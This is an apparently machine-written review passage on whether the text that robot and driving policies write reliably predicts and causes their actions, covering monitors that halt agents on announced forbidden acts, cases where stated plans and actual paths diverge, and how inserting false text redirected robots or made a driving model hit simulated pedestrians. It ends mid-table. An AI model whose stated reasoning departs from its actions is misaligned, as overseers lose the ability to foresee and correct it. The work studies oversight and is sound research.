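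Unfamiliar conditions made the actions much less reliable. A version trained on more tasks succeeded in 89% of trials in familiar scenes and 25% with a new background and camera position. Its success rate at putting a bowl in the bottom drawer and closing it fell from 98% to 2%, although the instruction, and therefore the correct plan, had not changed. The same policy succeeded in 38% of trials on new combinations of familiar skills. Wu and colleagues don't report how often the text was right in these harder tests. They mainly blame the actions, which is plausible because success rose when they selected, from the policy's own actions, those that fit its plan.

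Belkhale and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about RT-H. The robot succeeded far more often when a person supplied the motion phrases, so they concluded that choosing the phrase was often the bottleneck. The difference probably comes from how detailed the text is. A developer can expect more failures with correct text if the text is coarse, and more errors in the text itself if it is fine-grained.

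### Why the correct phrase overstates prediction

RT-H's action error on kitchen tasks drops from 24.9 with its own motion phrases to 17.9 with the correct ones. This drop is not a direct measure of how well text predicts movement, because the correct phrases are derived from the movements that the model has to predict, so each phrase already contains some information about them.

A model's action error can be misleadingly low when the model is given text computed from the recording. Suppose a demonstrator moves an arm one unit to the left or one unit to the right with equal probability, and nothing in the image indicates which. A model that always predicts the midpoint has a mean squared error of 1. If the model receives "left" or "right" as computed from the recording, it can reduce the error to 0. When the robot is running, the movement hasn't happened yet, so the policy has to guess the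 word. If it acts on its guess, its action differs from the demonstrator's by two units half the time, for a mean squared error of 2.

An operator could still predict every movement of this arm by reading its phrase, because the error measures the distance from the demonstrator's movement, not whether the robot does what its own text describes. A better test for the operator would be to record RT-H's own phrases during real trials, apply the labelling rule to the movements that followed, and calculate the share of phrases that match.

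The fall from 24.9 to 17.9 does indicate that RT-H's action generator uses the phrase, because supplying a better one would otherwise have made no difference. Belkhale and colleagues report the best saved version of the model in each case, so the two figures may come from different versions, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

### Stopping an agent that announces a forbidden act

If text reliably predicts an action, software can stop the action before it happens. *Thought Cloning* (Hu and Clune, 2023) tested this with an agent in BabyAI, a simulated grid world of nine rooms containing coloured balls, keys, boxes and doors. The agent receives a written mission and sees the 7 × 7 cells in front of it. It can turn left or right, move forward, pick up an object, drop it, or operate a door.

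At every step, one part of Hu and Clune's agent writes a short thought, and another part chooses an action based on the thought, the mission and the observations so far. They trained both parts on a million demonstrations by a hand-coded program that solves the missions. They used fixed rules to translate the program's internal state into words. For example, a step in its search became "open red door to explore". They also added occasional random thoughts and actions to make the data noisier.

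The prediction score was the share of the agent's actions, excluding movement, that it had announced in its thoughts beforehand. The score was nearly perfect, even on missions much longer and more complex than those in training.

Hu and Clune then forbade certain acts and halted the agent whenever it stated in its thoughts that it would do one. The forbidden act was touching a red item in one test, picking up a ball in another, and picking up the object the mission asked for in the third. Halting prevented almost all the forbidden acts in each test, averaged over five training runs, though they report the fractions only in a bar chart. They didn't have to retrain the agent for any of the three rules, so an operator could change the rules after deployment.

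The measure counts only forbidden acts, so software that halted the agent at every thought would also score perfectly. Judging whether the method is practical would also require knowing how many harmless episodes it interrupted.

Stopping an agent based on its written thoughts is much easier in the grid world than with a robot arm, because the training thoughts came from the program that chose the demonstrated actions. Most labels for robot arms are explanations that another model wrote afterwards. The grid-world agent also receives the type and colour of each visible item as numbers, so it can't misread a camera image. A robot that mistakes a knife for a spoon could write "pick up the spoon", and a filter looking for the word "knife" would let it continue.

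Actions in the grid world also differ from those of a robot arm. Picking up a ball in the grid world is a single step, and the simulation pauses while the software checks the thought. An arm may already be moving, and may be executing a chunk of 50 actions based on text that is half a minute old. Many dangerous movements also have harmless descriptions. "Move arm forward" can knock over a glass or hit a hand, depending on the path and speed. Hu and Clune excluded movement around the grid from their prediction score, but most of what an arm does is movement of that kind.

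Hu and Clune's experience of debugging their agent may transfer more easily to robot policies. An early version did well in training but often failed in tests. They could see the reason in its thoughts, where it kept switching between the same wrong plans. They realised that the action part had always received correct thoughts during training, so the agent had never practised recovering from its own mistakes. Switching abruptly to the agent's own thoughts produced nonsense, but gradually replacing the correct thoughts with them solved the problem. Developers who train a robot policy only on correct text could check its logs for the same repeated switching between wrong plans.

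When Hu and Clune gave the agent correct thoughts from the solving program, it completed nearly all of the hardest missions. So its failures came mostly from the thoughts it wrote, unlike those of Wu and colleagues' robot. The agent has only a few possible actions, which makes finding a plan much harder than carrying it out, whereas a robot arm can fail at a grasp that is easy to describe.

### Larger counts from driving models

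Yu and colleagues' annotators applied both judgements from the two-by-two table to 150 outputs of Alpamayo 1.5, a model that plans a car's path. Each output consisted of a short text and a planned path covering 6.4 seconds. The annotators called a text reliable if it described the scene correctly, proposed a safe manoeuvre and gave reasons that supported it.

The annotators found 100 of the 150 texts reliable. The planned path matched the text in 74 of these cases and departed from it in 26. Of the 26 that departed, 7 were unsafe (27%), compared with 2 of the 74 that matched (3%). This difference is too large to put down to chance, so a mismatch is a useful warning. But it misses some unsafe paths, since 2 of the 9 here matched their text. In a separate set of hazardous scenes that Yu and colleagues picked by hand, 5 of 15 unsafe paths matched their text.

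Of the 50 unreliable texts, 43 misdescribed the scene, for instance by placing a car from the next lane directly ahead. Only 7 proposed an unsafe manoeuvre. A text that gives a false reason can still predict the car's movement correctly, so it helps to judge the reason and the manoeuvre separately.

Reliability also varied with the manoeuvre. The texts were reliable in 61 of 75 cases involving lane keeping (81%), but in only 16 of 42 involving lane changes (38%) and 3 of 8 involving yielding. Lane changes and yielding are probably the manoeuvres a supervisor most wants explained. Yu and colleagues chose their examples to cover many kinds of scene and decision, so the overall rate of 67% doesn't describe ordinary driving.

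Software could make the second judgement, whether the movement matches the text, but it needs more than the path's coordinates. On a curved road, a car that keeps its lane moves sideways in raw coordinates, which can look like a lane change. Yu and colleagues asked four AI models to detect mismatches and scored them by $F_1$, which combines the share of alarms that were correct with the share of mismatches found, and is 1 for a perfect detector. The scores were 0.56 to 0.62 when the models received only the path's coordinates, and 0.65 to 0.82 when they also received its position relative to the lanes, though false alarms remained common.

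In *Is VLA Reasoning Faithful?*, Mayumu, Deng and Mukala (2026) report a much lower figure for the related model Alpamayo-R1, a "reasoning fidelity" of 42.5%. They ran the model three times on each of 100 recorded scenes and scored the 282 outputs for which they had labels of nearby objects. The 42.5% is the average of an object score of 35.3% and an action score of 49.6%.

A program computed the object score by searching the text for keywords and comparing them with automatic labels:

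$$F_{\text{entity}} = \frac{|M \cap P|}{|M \cup R|}$$

Here $M$ is the set of objects that the text mentions, $P$ the set present in the scene, and $R$ the set that the program marks as relevant because of their position. Suppose the scene contains a car ahead, another in the next lane and a pedestrian on the pavement, all marked as relevant. If the model writes "keep distance to the lead vehicle", the text may be true and sufficient, but it scores only 1/3. Mayumu and colleagues found only 25 mentions of absent objects, a rate of 8.9%, so most of the low score must come from omissions.

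Their count of 94 "missed pedestrians" has the same problem. It counts cases where the text didn't mention a pedestrian, but the model may still have detected one. The count can also include pedestrians up to 30 metres behind the car.

For the action score, the program checked the planned path against the manoeuvre in the text. An announced stop counted as carried out if the car's final speed was below 0.5 metres per second. The model carried out 62.1% of its announced stops, 69.0% of its announced decelerations and all of its announced lane-keeping. Some of the failed stops may be harmless, because a car braking for a distant red light may still be rolling when the planned path ends.

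The action score is also lower than the mismatches alone would make it. A score of 49.6% implies about 142 failures in 282 outputs, but Mayumu and colleagues count only 78 mismatches between text and path. In the other failures, the keyword search may have found no action in the text that it could test. The 42.5% is therefore a poor estimate of how often the text is false or the car departs from it. More worryingly, in 50 of the 78 mismatches, the text announced a stop or a deceleration but the path had the car continue.

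Mayumu and colleagues also give a formal condition for perfect faithfulness, $I(R; T \mid X) \approx 0$, which means that once the scene $X$ is known, the text $R$ provides no further information about the path $T$. A model that wrote the same sentence in every scene would meet this condition. OneTwoVLA would violate it in the experiment with two identical cubes, because its text specified which cube the arm would take and the image did not. By this condition, useless text therefore scores better than text that settles a choice. The percentages above don't depend on the condition.

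Finally, they blurred the front camera's image and covered a tenth of it. Both the text and the path changed in 221 of 265 comparisons, and only the path changed in 38 (14.3%). An operator watching for a change in the text would have had no warning in those 38 cases. It is unclear how many of the changes were caused by altering the image, since the text also changed in 88 of the 100 scenes when only the random seed was different.

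A change in the text can be a useful warning that the path has changed, even if the text didn't cause the change. *Lost in Fog* (2026) tested Alpamayo-R1 on 1,996 driving sequences under eight kinds of disturbance, including camera noise and fog. When a disturbance changed the text, the path deviated 5.3 times as much as when the text stayed the same. The disturbance may have affected the text and the path separately.

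Yu and colleagues report that a human evaluation by Foutter and colleagues found that reinforcement learning often improved the driving path while the text stayed the same or got worse.

### Whether people foresee more with the text

None of these comparisons between text and movement establishes that a person who reads the text can predict the movement better than one who doesn't. Belkhale and colleagues suggest displaying RT-H's current phrase so that operators know what the robot is about to do and can choose better corrections, but they didn't test whether the display helps. Zawalski and colleagues counted the robot's successes, not people's predictions. Yu and colleagues' annotators compared each text with a path they could already see, which is easier than predicting the path.

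A user study could pause a video before each subtask and ask people which object the robot will approach and whether it will succeed. One group would see the camera images and the instruction, and the other would also see the text. The first group provides a necessary baseline, because many subtasks are easy to guess. In the invented table, a reader who always trusted the text would correctly predict 79 of the 100 subtasks. If people without the text correctly predicted 76, the text would have added only three correct predictions.

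The study would also need plenty of failures, because both groups will probably predict the action when a robot is about to pick up the right screwdriver. If the robot is about to reach for the hammer instead, only the group with the text has a chance of knowing, and only if they notice where the box is before the robot acts. With RT-H, they may have less than a second to do so.

The text could also make predictions worse. Mayumu and colleagues argue that announcing a stop that never happens is arguably worse than saying nothing, because it invites misplaced trust. The study could test this by reporting separate results for cases where the robot does something other than what its text says. If readers do worse than the other group in those cases, the text has misled them.

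## Testing whether the text causes the action

A policy's text and actions can agree without the text causing the actions, because both depend on the image and the instruction. A driving model may write that it will stop at a red light and then brake, but it might have braked without writing anything.

In *VLADriveBench*, counting how often the text matched the action and changing the text led to opposite conclusions. The researchers ran three driving models in a simulator and compared the change of speed that each text announced with the speed the model then commanded. ORION had the highest agreement, between 74% and 100% in every kind of scene and at every distance. Alpamayo 1.5 had much lower agreement in some situations, falling to 13% as it approached a car blocking its lane. The researchers attribute such drops to timing, because the model braked early and its text still called for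 braking when its own car was already crawling.

The next test replaced ORION's text at every step of a drive along an empty road with a single text that had made the model brake. The distance the model planned to cover in the next three seconds shrank at 81.9% of steps, by 0.44 metres on average. But the same words in random order shrank it at 81.4% of steps, by 0.43 metres, and strings of the single word "depicts" had almost twice the effect of the original text. The only hand-written text that made the car brake more than usual was one telling it to accelerate. The text therefore affects ORION's driving, but not through its meaning, so ORION lacks causal dependence.

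Alpamayo 1.5 did respond to the meaning of the text. On an empty road, text about a pedestrian ahead shortened the path planned for the next two seconds by 0.35 metres, text about a car ahead shortened it by 0.39 metres, and text calling for acceleration lengthened it by 0.08 metres. When the researchers kept inserting the text about a car, the vehicle had covered 20 metres less than usual after 5.9 seconds. The researchers suspect that the text had more influence than it would on real roads, because Alpamayo learned from real footage and the simulator's images were unfamiliar.

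### Four ways to change the text

Each test keeps the observation $o$ and the instruction $g$ fixed, replaces the policy's text $z$ with another text $z'$, and compares the resulting actions. The tests below are ordered from weakest to strongest.

| Test | The new text $z'$ | What else could change the action |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the text short | The first few parts of the policy's own text | The policy never learned to act on an unfinished text |
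| Empty it | Nothing, or meaningless padding | The policy never learned to act without text |
| Corrupt it | The policy's text with wrong or scrambled words | Incoherent text disrupts the policy whatever it says |
| Replace it | The text the policy would write for another instruction | Contradictory inputs disrupt the policy |

In any of these tests, the action may change only because the policy is confused. Confusion is a poor explanation if the new action matches the new text, but only tests that corrupt or replace the text can show such a match.

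### Cutting the text short

Duan and colleagues cut the text short to measure what they call action faithfulness, by which they mean how far the action depends on the text. They force the policy to act after it has written only the first $i$ of the $N$ parts of its text. They then compare this action, $A_i$, with the action $A$ that follows the whole text:

$$AF_i = \lVert A_i - A \rVert_1$$

The right side is the L1 distance, the sum of the absolute differences between the two actions' components. For a hypothetical three-component action, if the policy would output (0.2, 0.0, 0.5) after its plan and (0.5, −0.1, 0.5) after the whole text, the distance is 0.3 + 0.1 + 0 = 0.4. Duan and colleagues take a large distance as a sign that the action depends on the remaining text.

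Duan and colleagues plotted the scores over 1,000 steps of LIBERO tasks. Ordinary embodied chain-of-thought and Fast ECoT, which reuses text from the previous step, had similar scores at most points in the text. Fast ECoT scored slightly lower when the policy acted without its list of visible objects, and the asynchronous version generally scored lower. They suggest that outdated text explains both results. When the policy had written nothing, the distance was notably small.

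The last result is a problem for using the distance to measure how much the missing text matters. The distance should be largest when all of the text is missing, but the action without any text was fairly close to the action after the complete text, and actions after partial text were further from it.

The policy's training is a likely explanation. The policy is built on OpenVLA, which acts without writing text, so Duan and colleagues suspect that it can still do so. But they fine-tuned it only on complete text, so it never learned to act on text that stops after the subtask. Cutting the text there may therefore change the action even if the policy makes no use of the missing part. Before the test, training the policy with random parts of its text missing could reduce this problem. The distance still wouldn't give the direction of the change, so it couldn't show whether the missing part moves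 the arm as it describes.

### Emptying the text

Removing all the text avoids unfinished input, but a policy that has always acted on text may not cope with its absence either. Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, at least kept the length the same by replacing the words with padding. They tested a driving model and calculated how much its own text raised the probability of the correct decision $a$:

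$$c = \log p(a \mid o, g, z) - \log p(a \mid o, g, \tilde z)$$

Here $\tilde z$ is the padding. When the model had to choose a direction, $c$ averaged 1.81. If the logarithms are natural, the correct decision was typically about six times as probable with the text as with padding. Replacing the camera image with a black frame had a much smaller effect, a factor of about 1.3. When the model had to plot a path to a target, the image mattered more than the text, with factors of about 1.6 for the image and 1.1 for the text.

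The researchers also trained a version that wrote before deciding in half of its examples and decided before writing in the other half. When this version wrote first, it chose directions almost as well as the original, but $c$ was only 0.31. It may have relied less on its text, but the padding probably also harmed it less because it had been trained to decide without text.

Removing the text measures how well the policy performs without it, not how much the policy uses the text when it is present. DeepThinkVLA's success rate hardly changed when Yin and colleagues masked its text, but fell by more than ten points when they replaced the text with random words.

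A tester should also check whether the policy writes its text before or after choosing an action. When the driving model decides first and explains afterwards, deleting the explanation can't change the decision, because text written after an action can't have caused it.

### Corrupting the text

Lin, Zhou and colleagues also gave the driving model false text. Its $F_1$ score for choosing a direction was 72.1% with its own text. The score fell to 11.8% when they inserted a fixed text that didn't fit the scene. It was 16.8% when they randomly inverted the direction words in the model's own text, which left a plausible description with a wrong conclusion.

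The paper concludes that the model follows the conclusion of its reasoning and does not merely match words. The experiment shows that the direction words matter, but it doesn't rule out word matching, because a model that copied one direction word from its text and ignored the rest would fail in much the same way.

The planned path changed far less. Its average error rose from 1.83 metres to 2.00 with the unrelated text and to 1.88 with the inverted words. The model can take the direction for its decision from a word in the text, but the text probably contains nothing as precise as the points on a path, so the model has to take those mostly from the image. For a robot arm, this suggests testing the choice of target separately from the movement towards it.

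ORION's case shows that corruption tests need a control with the same words in random order. If scrambled text has as much effect as false text, the meaning isn't responsible for the effect. The type of corruption also matters. On forty LIBERO tasks, Trinh and colleagues compared several ways of corrupting DeepThinkVLA's text, including shuffled sentences, reversed direction words and random tokens. Swapping object names did the most damage.

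### Supplying the text for another instruction

Replacement text written for another task is still coherent and has a definite meaning. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) provides an example to follow for this test, using language models that choose actions in text. The researchers combined the prompt from one decision with reasoning from another that had led to a different action. When about 90% of the borrowed reasoning was included, the language model preferred the action that belonged to that reasoning in 68.9% of cases.

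A control experiment combined prompts with transplanted reasoning that led to the same action. The preferred action matched the reasoning in 98.5% of these cases, so transplanting the text did little harm in itself. The prompt apparently accounts for most of the difference between the two figures.

Trinh and colleagues adapted the idea to a robot arm controlled by DeepThinkVLA. In the October 2026 version of their paper, they report results on LIBERO-Goal, a suite of ten tasks such as turning on the stove, opening a drawer or putting a wine bottle on a rack. The tasks all take place in one scene, where any of them is possible, so the image can't show which one the robot should do.

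To create disagreement, a program replaces each object name in a text with another from a list of 29. For example, "turn on the stove" may become "turn on the cream cheese box". The researchers applied this swap to either the instruction or the policy's own text and ran 600 episodes in each condition, with 20 per task for each of three random seeds.

| Instruction | Text the actions depend on | Success |
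|---|---|---|
| Correct | The policy's own | 97.3% |
| Correct | The policy's own, with object names swapped | 76.5% |
| Object names swapped | The policy's own, written from the swapped instruction | 11.5% |
| Object names swapped | The text the policy writes for the correct instruction | 59.3% |

For the last condition, the software ran the policy on the current image and the correct instruction, kept the text and discarded the actions. It then gave the policy this text and the swapped instruction. It repeated both steps before every chunk of ten actions, so the text was always based on a recent image. Information about the correct goal could reach the actions only through the text.

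Swapping the instruction lowered the success rate from 97.3% to 11.5%, a drop of 85.8 percentage points. Supplying the right text raised it to 59.3%, recovering 47.8 points, or about 56% of the drop. Success rose on all ten tasks, with gains ranging from 10 points for putting the wine bottle on the rack to 87 for turning on the stove. If the text made no difference and each task were equally likely to go up or down, the chance of all ten rising would be $1/2^{10}$, about 0.1%.

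This is strong evidence that DeepThinkVLA's text helps cause its actions. If the text had only restated what the image showed, replacing it could not have brought the robot back to the right task. It is less clear how much of the gain came from supplying the right text and how much from removing the wrong text. To separate these two effects, the researchers would have to run the swapped instruction with no text.

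### The failed prediction and the editing procedure

Before running the last condition, Trinh and colleagues wrote down a prediction that the right text would bring success to within 5–15 points of the clean runs. They expected the text, not the instruction, to determine which object the arm goes for. The remaining gap was 38.0 points, and they report the prediction as falsified.

The most obvious explanation is that DeepThinkVLA also takes the goal directly from the instruction. A contradiction between the instruction and the plan may also disrupt the policy, regardless of their content. To tell these explanations apart, Trinh and colleagues suggest rewording the instruction with synonyms, which changes it without contradicting the plan.

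The procedure for inserting text may also have contributed. DeepThinkVLA normally writes its text and produces its actions in a single run. In the two conditions with edited or supplied text, the software ran the policy once to get the text, then built a new input for a second run. In that input, the markers for the beginning and end of the text each appeared twice instead of once.

The researchers checked this procedure at only one moment of one task. When they put the policy's own text back in, the first action changed by up to 0.024, compared with 0.092 for the largest shift in that action. They did not measure the effect on success over whole episodes. The extra markers contain no information about the goal, so they can't explain why the arm returned to the right task. But if the procedure itself lowers success, the 20.8-point loss from corrupted text is an overestimate and the 47.8-point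 recovery is an underestimate.

*VLADriveBench* ran the missing control by decoding each driving model's own text and reinserting it with the same procedure used for the edited texts. The planned paths did not change in any of the 24 experiments.

### What the arm did with the wrong names

Swapping the names only in the text lowered success from 97.3% to 76.5%, but this doesn't show what the arm did when it failed. Trinh and colleagues looked at recordings of five episodes in which the instruction was to turn on the stove. In three of them, the altered text named a basket, a moka pot or milk, none of which was in the scene, and the robot turned on the stove anyway. In the other two, the text named the cream cheese, which was in the scene. One text read "Turn the knob on the cream cheese." Both times, the robot acted on the cream cheese and failed the task.

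Five episodes of one task are too few to establish a pattern. But most of the names on the list refer to objects that aren't in LIBERO-Goal's scene. If the robot tends to ignore those names, the average loss of 20.8 points understates how much an edit naming a visible object can redirect the robot.

When the instruction conflicts with the policy's own text, which one the robot follows varies from model to model. A person or program with access to the text can use it to correct the robot's behaviour or to misdirect the robot.

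### When the scene already fixes the goal

Wrong object names in the text lowered scores much less in the other LIBERO suites than in LIBERO-Goal. In an earlier series of runs with the correct instruction, Trinh and colleagues measured drops of 19.3 points on LIBERO-Goal, 6.2 on LIBERO-Spatial, 4.7 on LIBERO-Long and 3.2 on LIBERO-Object.

The suites differ in how much the policy needs language to identify the task:

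- LIBERO-Goal has ten different goals in one scene, so only language can determine the goal.
- In LIBERO-Spatial, the goal is always to put a bowl on a plate. Language only settles which of two identical bowls to take.
- LIBERO-Long has ten tasks spread over nine scenes, so in most cases there is only one task to do in a scene.
- In LIBERO-Object, the robot always puts something in a basket. Language names the object, but each of the ten scenes has its own task, so a policy could learn to recognise the task from the scene.

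When the text names the wrong object in one of the last three suites, the instruction still identifies the right task, and the scene usually identifies it too or narrows the options. On LIBERO-Goal, only the instruction identifies the task. This difference fits the results, although the suites also differ in other ways, such as how long the tasks take.

The image can limit the text's influence in driving as well. *VLADriveBench* placed obstacles on a simulated road and repeatedly inserted text telling Alpamayo 1.5 that the road was clear and it should accelerate. The model always stopped when it used its own text, but with the false text it hit a pedestrian near the kerb in four of four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the road in three of four. The false text had no effect when a stopped car filled the lane, so a test using only that obstacle would have missed the text's influence.

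Karnik and colleagues obtained a result for DeepThinkVLA that seems to contradict Trinh and colleagues. They used the version trained with reinforcement learning that was meant to connect its text with success. They tested it on LIBERO-Plus, which adds distracting objects to the four LIBERO suites and changes their textures and lighting. The instruction was always correct, and they ran the same 100 episodes with each type of text.

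| Text | Success | Gripper commands that differed from the original run |
|---|---|---|
| The policy's own | 86% | – |
| Corrected | 89% | 19.1% |
| Statements about what the gripper holds inverted | 87% | 26.7% |
| Object names changed | 87% | 25.8% |
| Spatial statements inverted | 88% | 24.2% |
| Intended action inverted, such as "release" for "grasp" | 91% | 18.8% |
| Gibberish | 90% | 22.2% |
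| None | 91% | 18.6% |

None of the differences in success is statistically significant. Editing the text did change the gripper's commands in about a fifth to a quarter of the edited chunks, but not in the direction the text called for. Writing "release" instead of "grasp" changed the commands less often than gibberish did, and no edit changed how close the gripper came to its target by more than 1.3 millimetres on average. In this experiment, DeepThinkVLA resembles ORION.

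The choice of tasks explains part of the disagreement. If a quarter of the 100 episodes came from each suite, the losses that Trinh and colleagues measured would average about 8 points. Karnik and colleagues found a gain of 1 point after changing object names, and their margin of error makes a loss of more than about 5 points unlikely. Something else probably contributes too, perhaps the way they changed the names or the altered scenes of LIBERO-Plus. Running both kinds of edit on LIBERO-Goal would help to settle the question. Karnik and colleagues also edited other statements, but these may affect DeepThinkVLA less than the target's name does.

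### A protocol for a robot arm

A tester with access to the policy's text could proceed as follows:

1. Choose a scene in which several tasks are possible from the same starting position, so that only language sets the goal. To check this, change the instruction and let the policy write its own text. Success at the original task should collapse. On LIBERO-Goal, the robot still put the bowl on the plate in 48% of episodes after the instruction had changed, so some tasks may need separate reporting.
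2. Write down the planned comparisons and the expected size of each effect before running them.
3. Put the policy's own text back in over whole episodes, using the procedure that will insert the edited texts. If this changes the success rate, use it as the baseline for every other condition.
4. Keep the instruction correct and run the policy with no text, with its own words in random order, and with the text it would write for another task in the same scene.
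5. Change the instruction to another task that is possible in the scene. Run the policy with the text it writes from that instruction, with no text, and with the text for the original task.
6. Use the same starting positions and random seeds in every condition. Score both the task in the instruction and the task in the text, and record which object the gripper approaches.
7. Repeat the test with edits to one kind of statement at a time, such as the target's name, its location, the next movement, or what the gripper is holding.
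8. Average the results for each task, and compare these averages across tasks.

The last step keeps a large number of episodes from making the results look more certain than they are. Sixty attempts to turn on the same stove share a goal, a wording and a set of objects, so they are weak evidence of how the policy will handle a wine bottle. Trinh and colleagues therefore treated their 600 episodes per condition as ten observations, one for each task. They estimated their margins of error by repeatedly drawing ten tasks at random from the ten, with repeats allowed, and calculating the average effect each time.

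Rerunning the same episodes would not have helped Trinh and colleagues, because their simulation gave identical results every time. New starting positions would make each task's average more accurate, but finding out whether an effect holds generally requires more tasks. With ten tasks, only large effects are likely to be detected. They had planned to test whether corrupting the instruction reduces performance less than corrupting the text does, but calculated that the test would have only a 39% chance of detecting the difference. Corrupting the instruction instead reduced performance by 17.2 points more than corrupting the text, a difference they report without a significance test.

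The combination of results matters more than any one success rate. If reinserting the policy's own text changes nothing, and the arm carries out whichever task a replacement text describes, the text controls the choice of task. If replacing the text lowers the success rate but doesn't send the arm to the new target, and words in random order do as much harm, the text disturbs the policy without directing it. If no edit has any effect, an operator can at most use the text to predict what the robot will do, and shouldn't expect to correct the robot by rewriting it.

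## Correcting the robot by editing its text

If a policy acts on its text, a person can try to rescue a failing run by changing that text. Zawalski and colleagues tested this on three of their hardest tasks: putting a mushroom in a tall cup, picking up an unfamiliar object, and picking up an object that isn't yellow. Without help, their embodied chain-of-thought policy succeeded in 32% of trials. They then let an operator interrupt each episode once with a remark such as "release the mushroom now!" or "the cup is tall". Each correction worked as follows:

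1. The software sent ChatGPT the instruction, the policy's current text, the remark and five worked examples of corrected texts.
2. ChatGPT wrote a new text in the policy's format, from the task and the plan down to the next motion.
3. The policy chose its actions from the new text, which the software kept fixed for five steps.

Success rose by 48 points, to 80%.

OpenVLA and RT-2-X also got one remark per episode. These policies write no text, so ChatGPT added the remark to their instruction. Both improved less than the policy that writes plans, though Zawalski and colleagues show the amounts only in a chart. Training probably explains much of the difference. OpenVLA learned from short instructions that name a task, so it had little practice with remarks like "the cup is tall", whereas the policy that writes plans had learned to act on sentences about where things are and which way to move.

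The experiment lacks a control in which the robot is interrupted and given back its own text, which is then held for five steps. In the paper's speed test, the success rate was only 9 points higher when the plan and subtask were held for five steps, so most of the 48-point gain must come from what the operator said.

### When to interrupt

An operator can react to the text before the arm has moved, or to the movement once it looks wrong. Reacting to the text leaves more time. If the policy has drawn its "screwdriver" box around a hammer, the operator can intervene before the arm moves. A response to the movement, such as "release the mushroom now!", depends on where the arm is at that moment and may be useless a second later. The operators who corrected RT-H did both, sometimes anticipating a failure and sometimes responding to one.

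Delay matters most for small movements. As an invented example, suppose an arm moves at 10 centimetres a second, and a person needs one second to notice a mistake and three to type "move arm left". The arm travels 40 centimetres before the correction arrives. RT-H has hotkeys for common phrases, which might cut the delay to a second and a half, but the arm would still travel 15 centimetres, which is too far if the gripper is about to hit a glass.

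In *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control*, Chen, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) built an interface that pauses the arm while the operator types. The operator interrupts the run, types a command, and clicks on the camera image to fill in any positions the command mentions, and then the run resumes. Pausing is harmless while the arm holds a mushroom over a table, but it could cause a spill if the arm is pouring.

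Speaking is quicker than typing. In *Yell At Your Robot*, Shi, Hu and colleagues (2024) used two policies to control a two-armed robot. The first uses recent images to choose a short command, and the second carries it out. When a person says "move the sponge a little lower", these words temporarily replace the first policy's command and go straight to the second policy. This saves time, but the person has to use commands that the second policy can follow.

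*Hi Robot* (Shi, Ichter and colleagues, 2025) instead sends the remark to the model that chooses the commands. This model normally runs once a second, but runs immediately when a person speaks or types. It also receives the camera images, so it can identify the object that "that's not trash" refers to and choose a suitable command for π0, which moves the arms. It can also reply aloud, for example to confirm what it has understood. The operator can speak more freely, but the model may misinterpret the remark, and the arms will then carry out the wrong command.

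### Which level to edit

The example of the mushroom and the white cup shows how much the level matters. The operator said "no, the cup is actually in front of the gripper", and the table shows two ways to turn that remark into an edit. The wording of the edits is invented.

| Field | The policy's text | Edit to the motion | Edit to the subtask |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUBTASK | Move to the cup. | Move to the cup. | Lift the mushroom above the rim of the cup. |
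| Reason for the move | The cup is positioned below the arm. | The cup is in front of the gripper. | Left for the policy to write |
| MOVE | Move down. | Move forward. | Left for the policy to write |

The first edit does exactly what the operator asked for, but it might well fail. The policy's text puts the gripper at [111, 61] and the cup's box at [124, 25, 176, 113]. If the coordinates start from the image's top left corner, as is usual, the gripper is 36 pixels below the cup's top edge. Depending on the camera angle, moving forward could push the mushroom into the side of the cup. To succeed with motions alone, the operator would need "move up", then "move forward", then "open gripper", each at the right moment, but an operator who can interrupt only once can supply only one of these.

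The second edit leaves those choices to the policy. It needs only one interruption, but the policy has to know what the new subtask means and judge the height correctly. A policy that has just misjudged the cup's position may misjudge it again and write "move down" under the corrected subtask. Zawalski and colleagues gave ChatGPT examples of both kinds of edit. The corrected text for "you are too low, move up" ends with the motion "Move up", while the text for "move to the pot" ends with the subtask, so the policy has to choose the motion.

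The correction format has no field for object boxes. If an operator says that the screwdriver is in the back right corner, ChatGPT can only describe this location in words. It receives no image, so it has to rely on the operator's description. An operator who can edit the boxes directly should also check the motion phrase, because it comes before the boxes and may still direct the arm to the wrong object.

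Belkhale and colleagues report that RT-H had very high success rates when operators corrected its motion phrases as needed, even on the most precise of the eight tasks, where the robot alone averaged 40%. RT-H also followed phrases that were unusual for the task. It could pull a napkin from a dispenser by moving right and down or up and backward, and it would move its arm away from a jar it was supposed to close. On tasks it had never trained on, such as wiping a table with a sponge, it picked up the object without help and needed a few well-timed phrases for the rest. For these new tasks, the paper gives individual examples but no success rates.

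A finer edit can also help when the policy's text is correct. If the text says "pick up the bag" and the gripper closes above the bag, repeating the subtask won't help, but "go a bit lower" may. The commands in *Yell At Your Robot* range from small adjustments like this one to actions such as using the sponge to open a bag wider, which RT-H's directional phrases can't express.

Chen, Bhatia and colleagues compared the levels directly. They trained a policy to follow six kinds of command: whole tasks, subtasks, motions, paths for the gripper, points in the image, and combinations of these. To get enough examples, they used software to expand the 38,000 task labels in their version of the Bridge data into nearly two million commands. Each command replaces the original instruction, so an operator's correction can't conflict with it.

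An operator who could use any kind of command, with at least two seconds between changes, brought success close to 100%. The researchers then allowed only one kind at a time:

- Points and paths worked best when the target was unfamiliar. The policy may not know the name of an object but can still grasp what is at the marked position.
- Motions worked best when the instruction depended on spatial relations, and they were the most effective single kind overall. The policy doesn't follow them blindly: told to move left, it moves left towards an object.
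- Tasks and subtasks were never the best choice in any category, but they were reliable for familiar steps, such as reaching for a known object.

The figure of nearly 100% is for a person and a robot working together. The person can issue a new command every two seconds, and so does much of the planning. The researchers present the result as an upper bound.

They also had a general-purpose model, Gemini 3.0, choose the commands in place of the person. In one run, the robot was supposed to put a hammer on a towel but confused the hammer with a toy mushroom. When Gemini could use only subtasks, it recognised the mistake and told the robot to drop the mushroom, but then it had to repeat "reach for the hammer", and the robot went back to the mushroom. When it could use every kind of command, it told the robot to move right and up to the hammer's handle. In another run, a subtask and a motion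 command had both failed to get the robot to lift a mushroom, so Gemini pointed to the mushroom's position. An operator whose correction has failed should therefore try a different kind of command before repeating the same one.

### Marking the image instead of typing

Some corrections are easier to draw than to describe. Ling and colleagues' policy lets a user draw a point, box or path on the main camera's image, at the start of an episode or during it. The model uses the mark as input when it writes its subtasks, target location and gripper path. This avoids the extra steps that editing this policy's finished text requires.

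The researchers tested marks in simulated scenes where words might not be enough to identify the target. The baseline was the same policy given a detailed written instruction.

| What the policy received | New toys | New fruit | New tools | Similar objects in other colours | Identical objects in other places |
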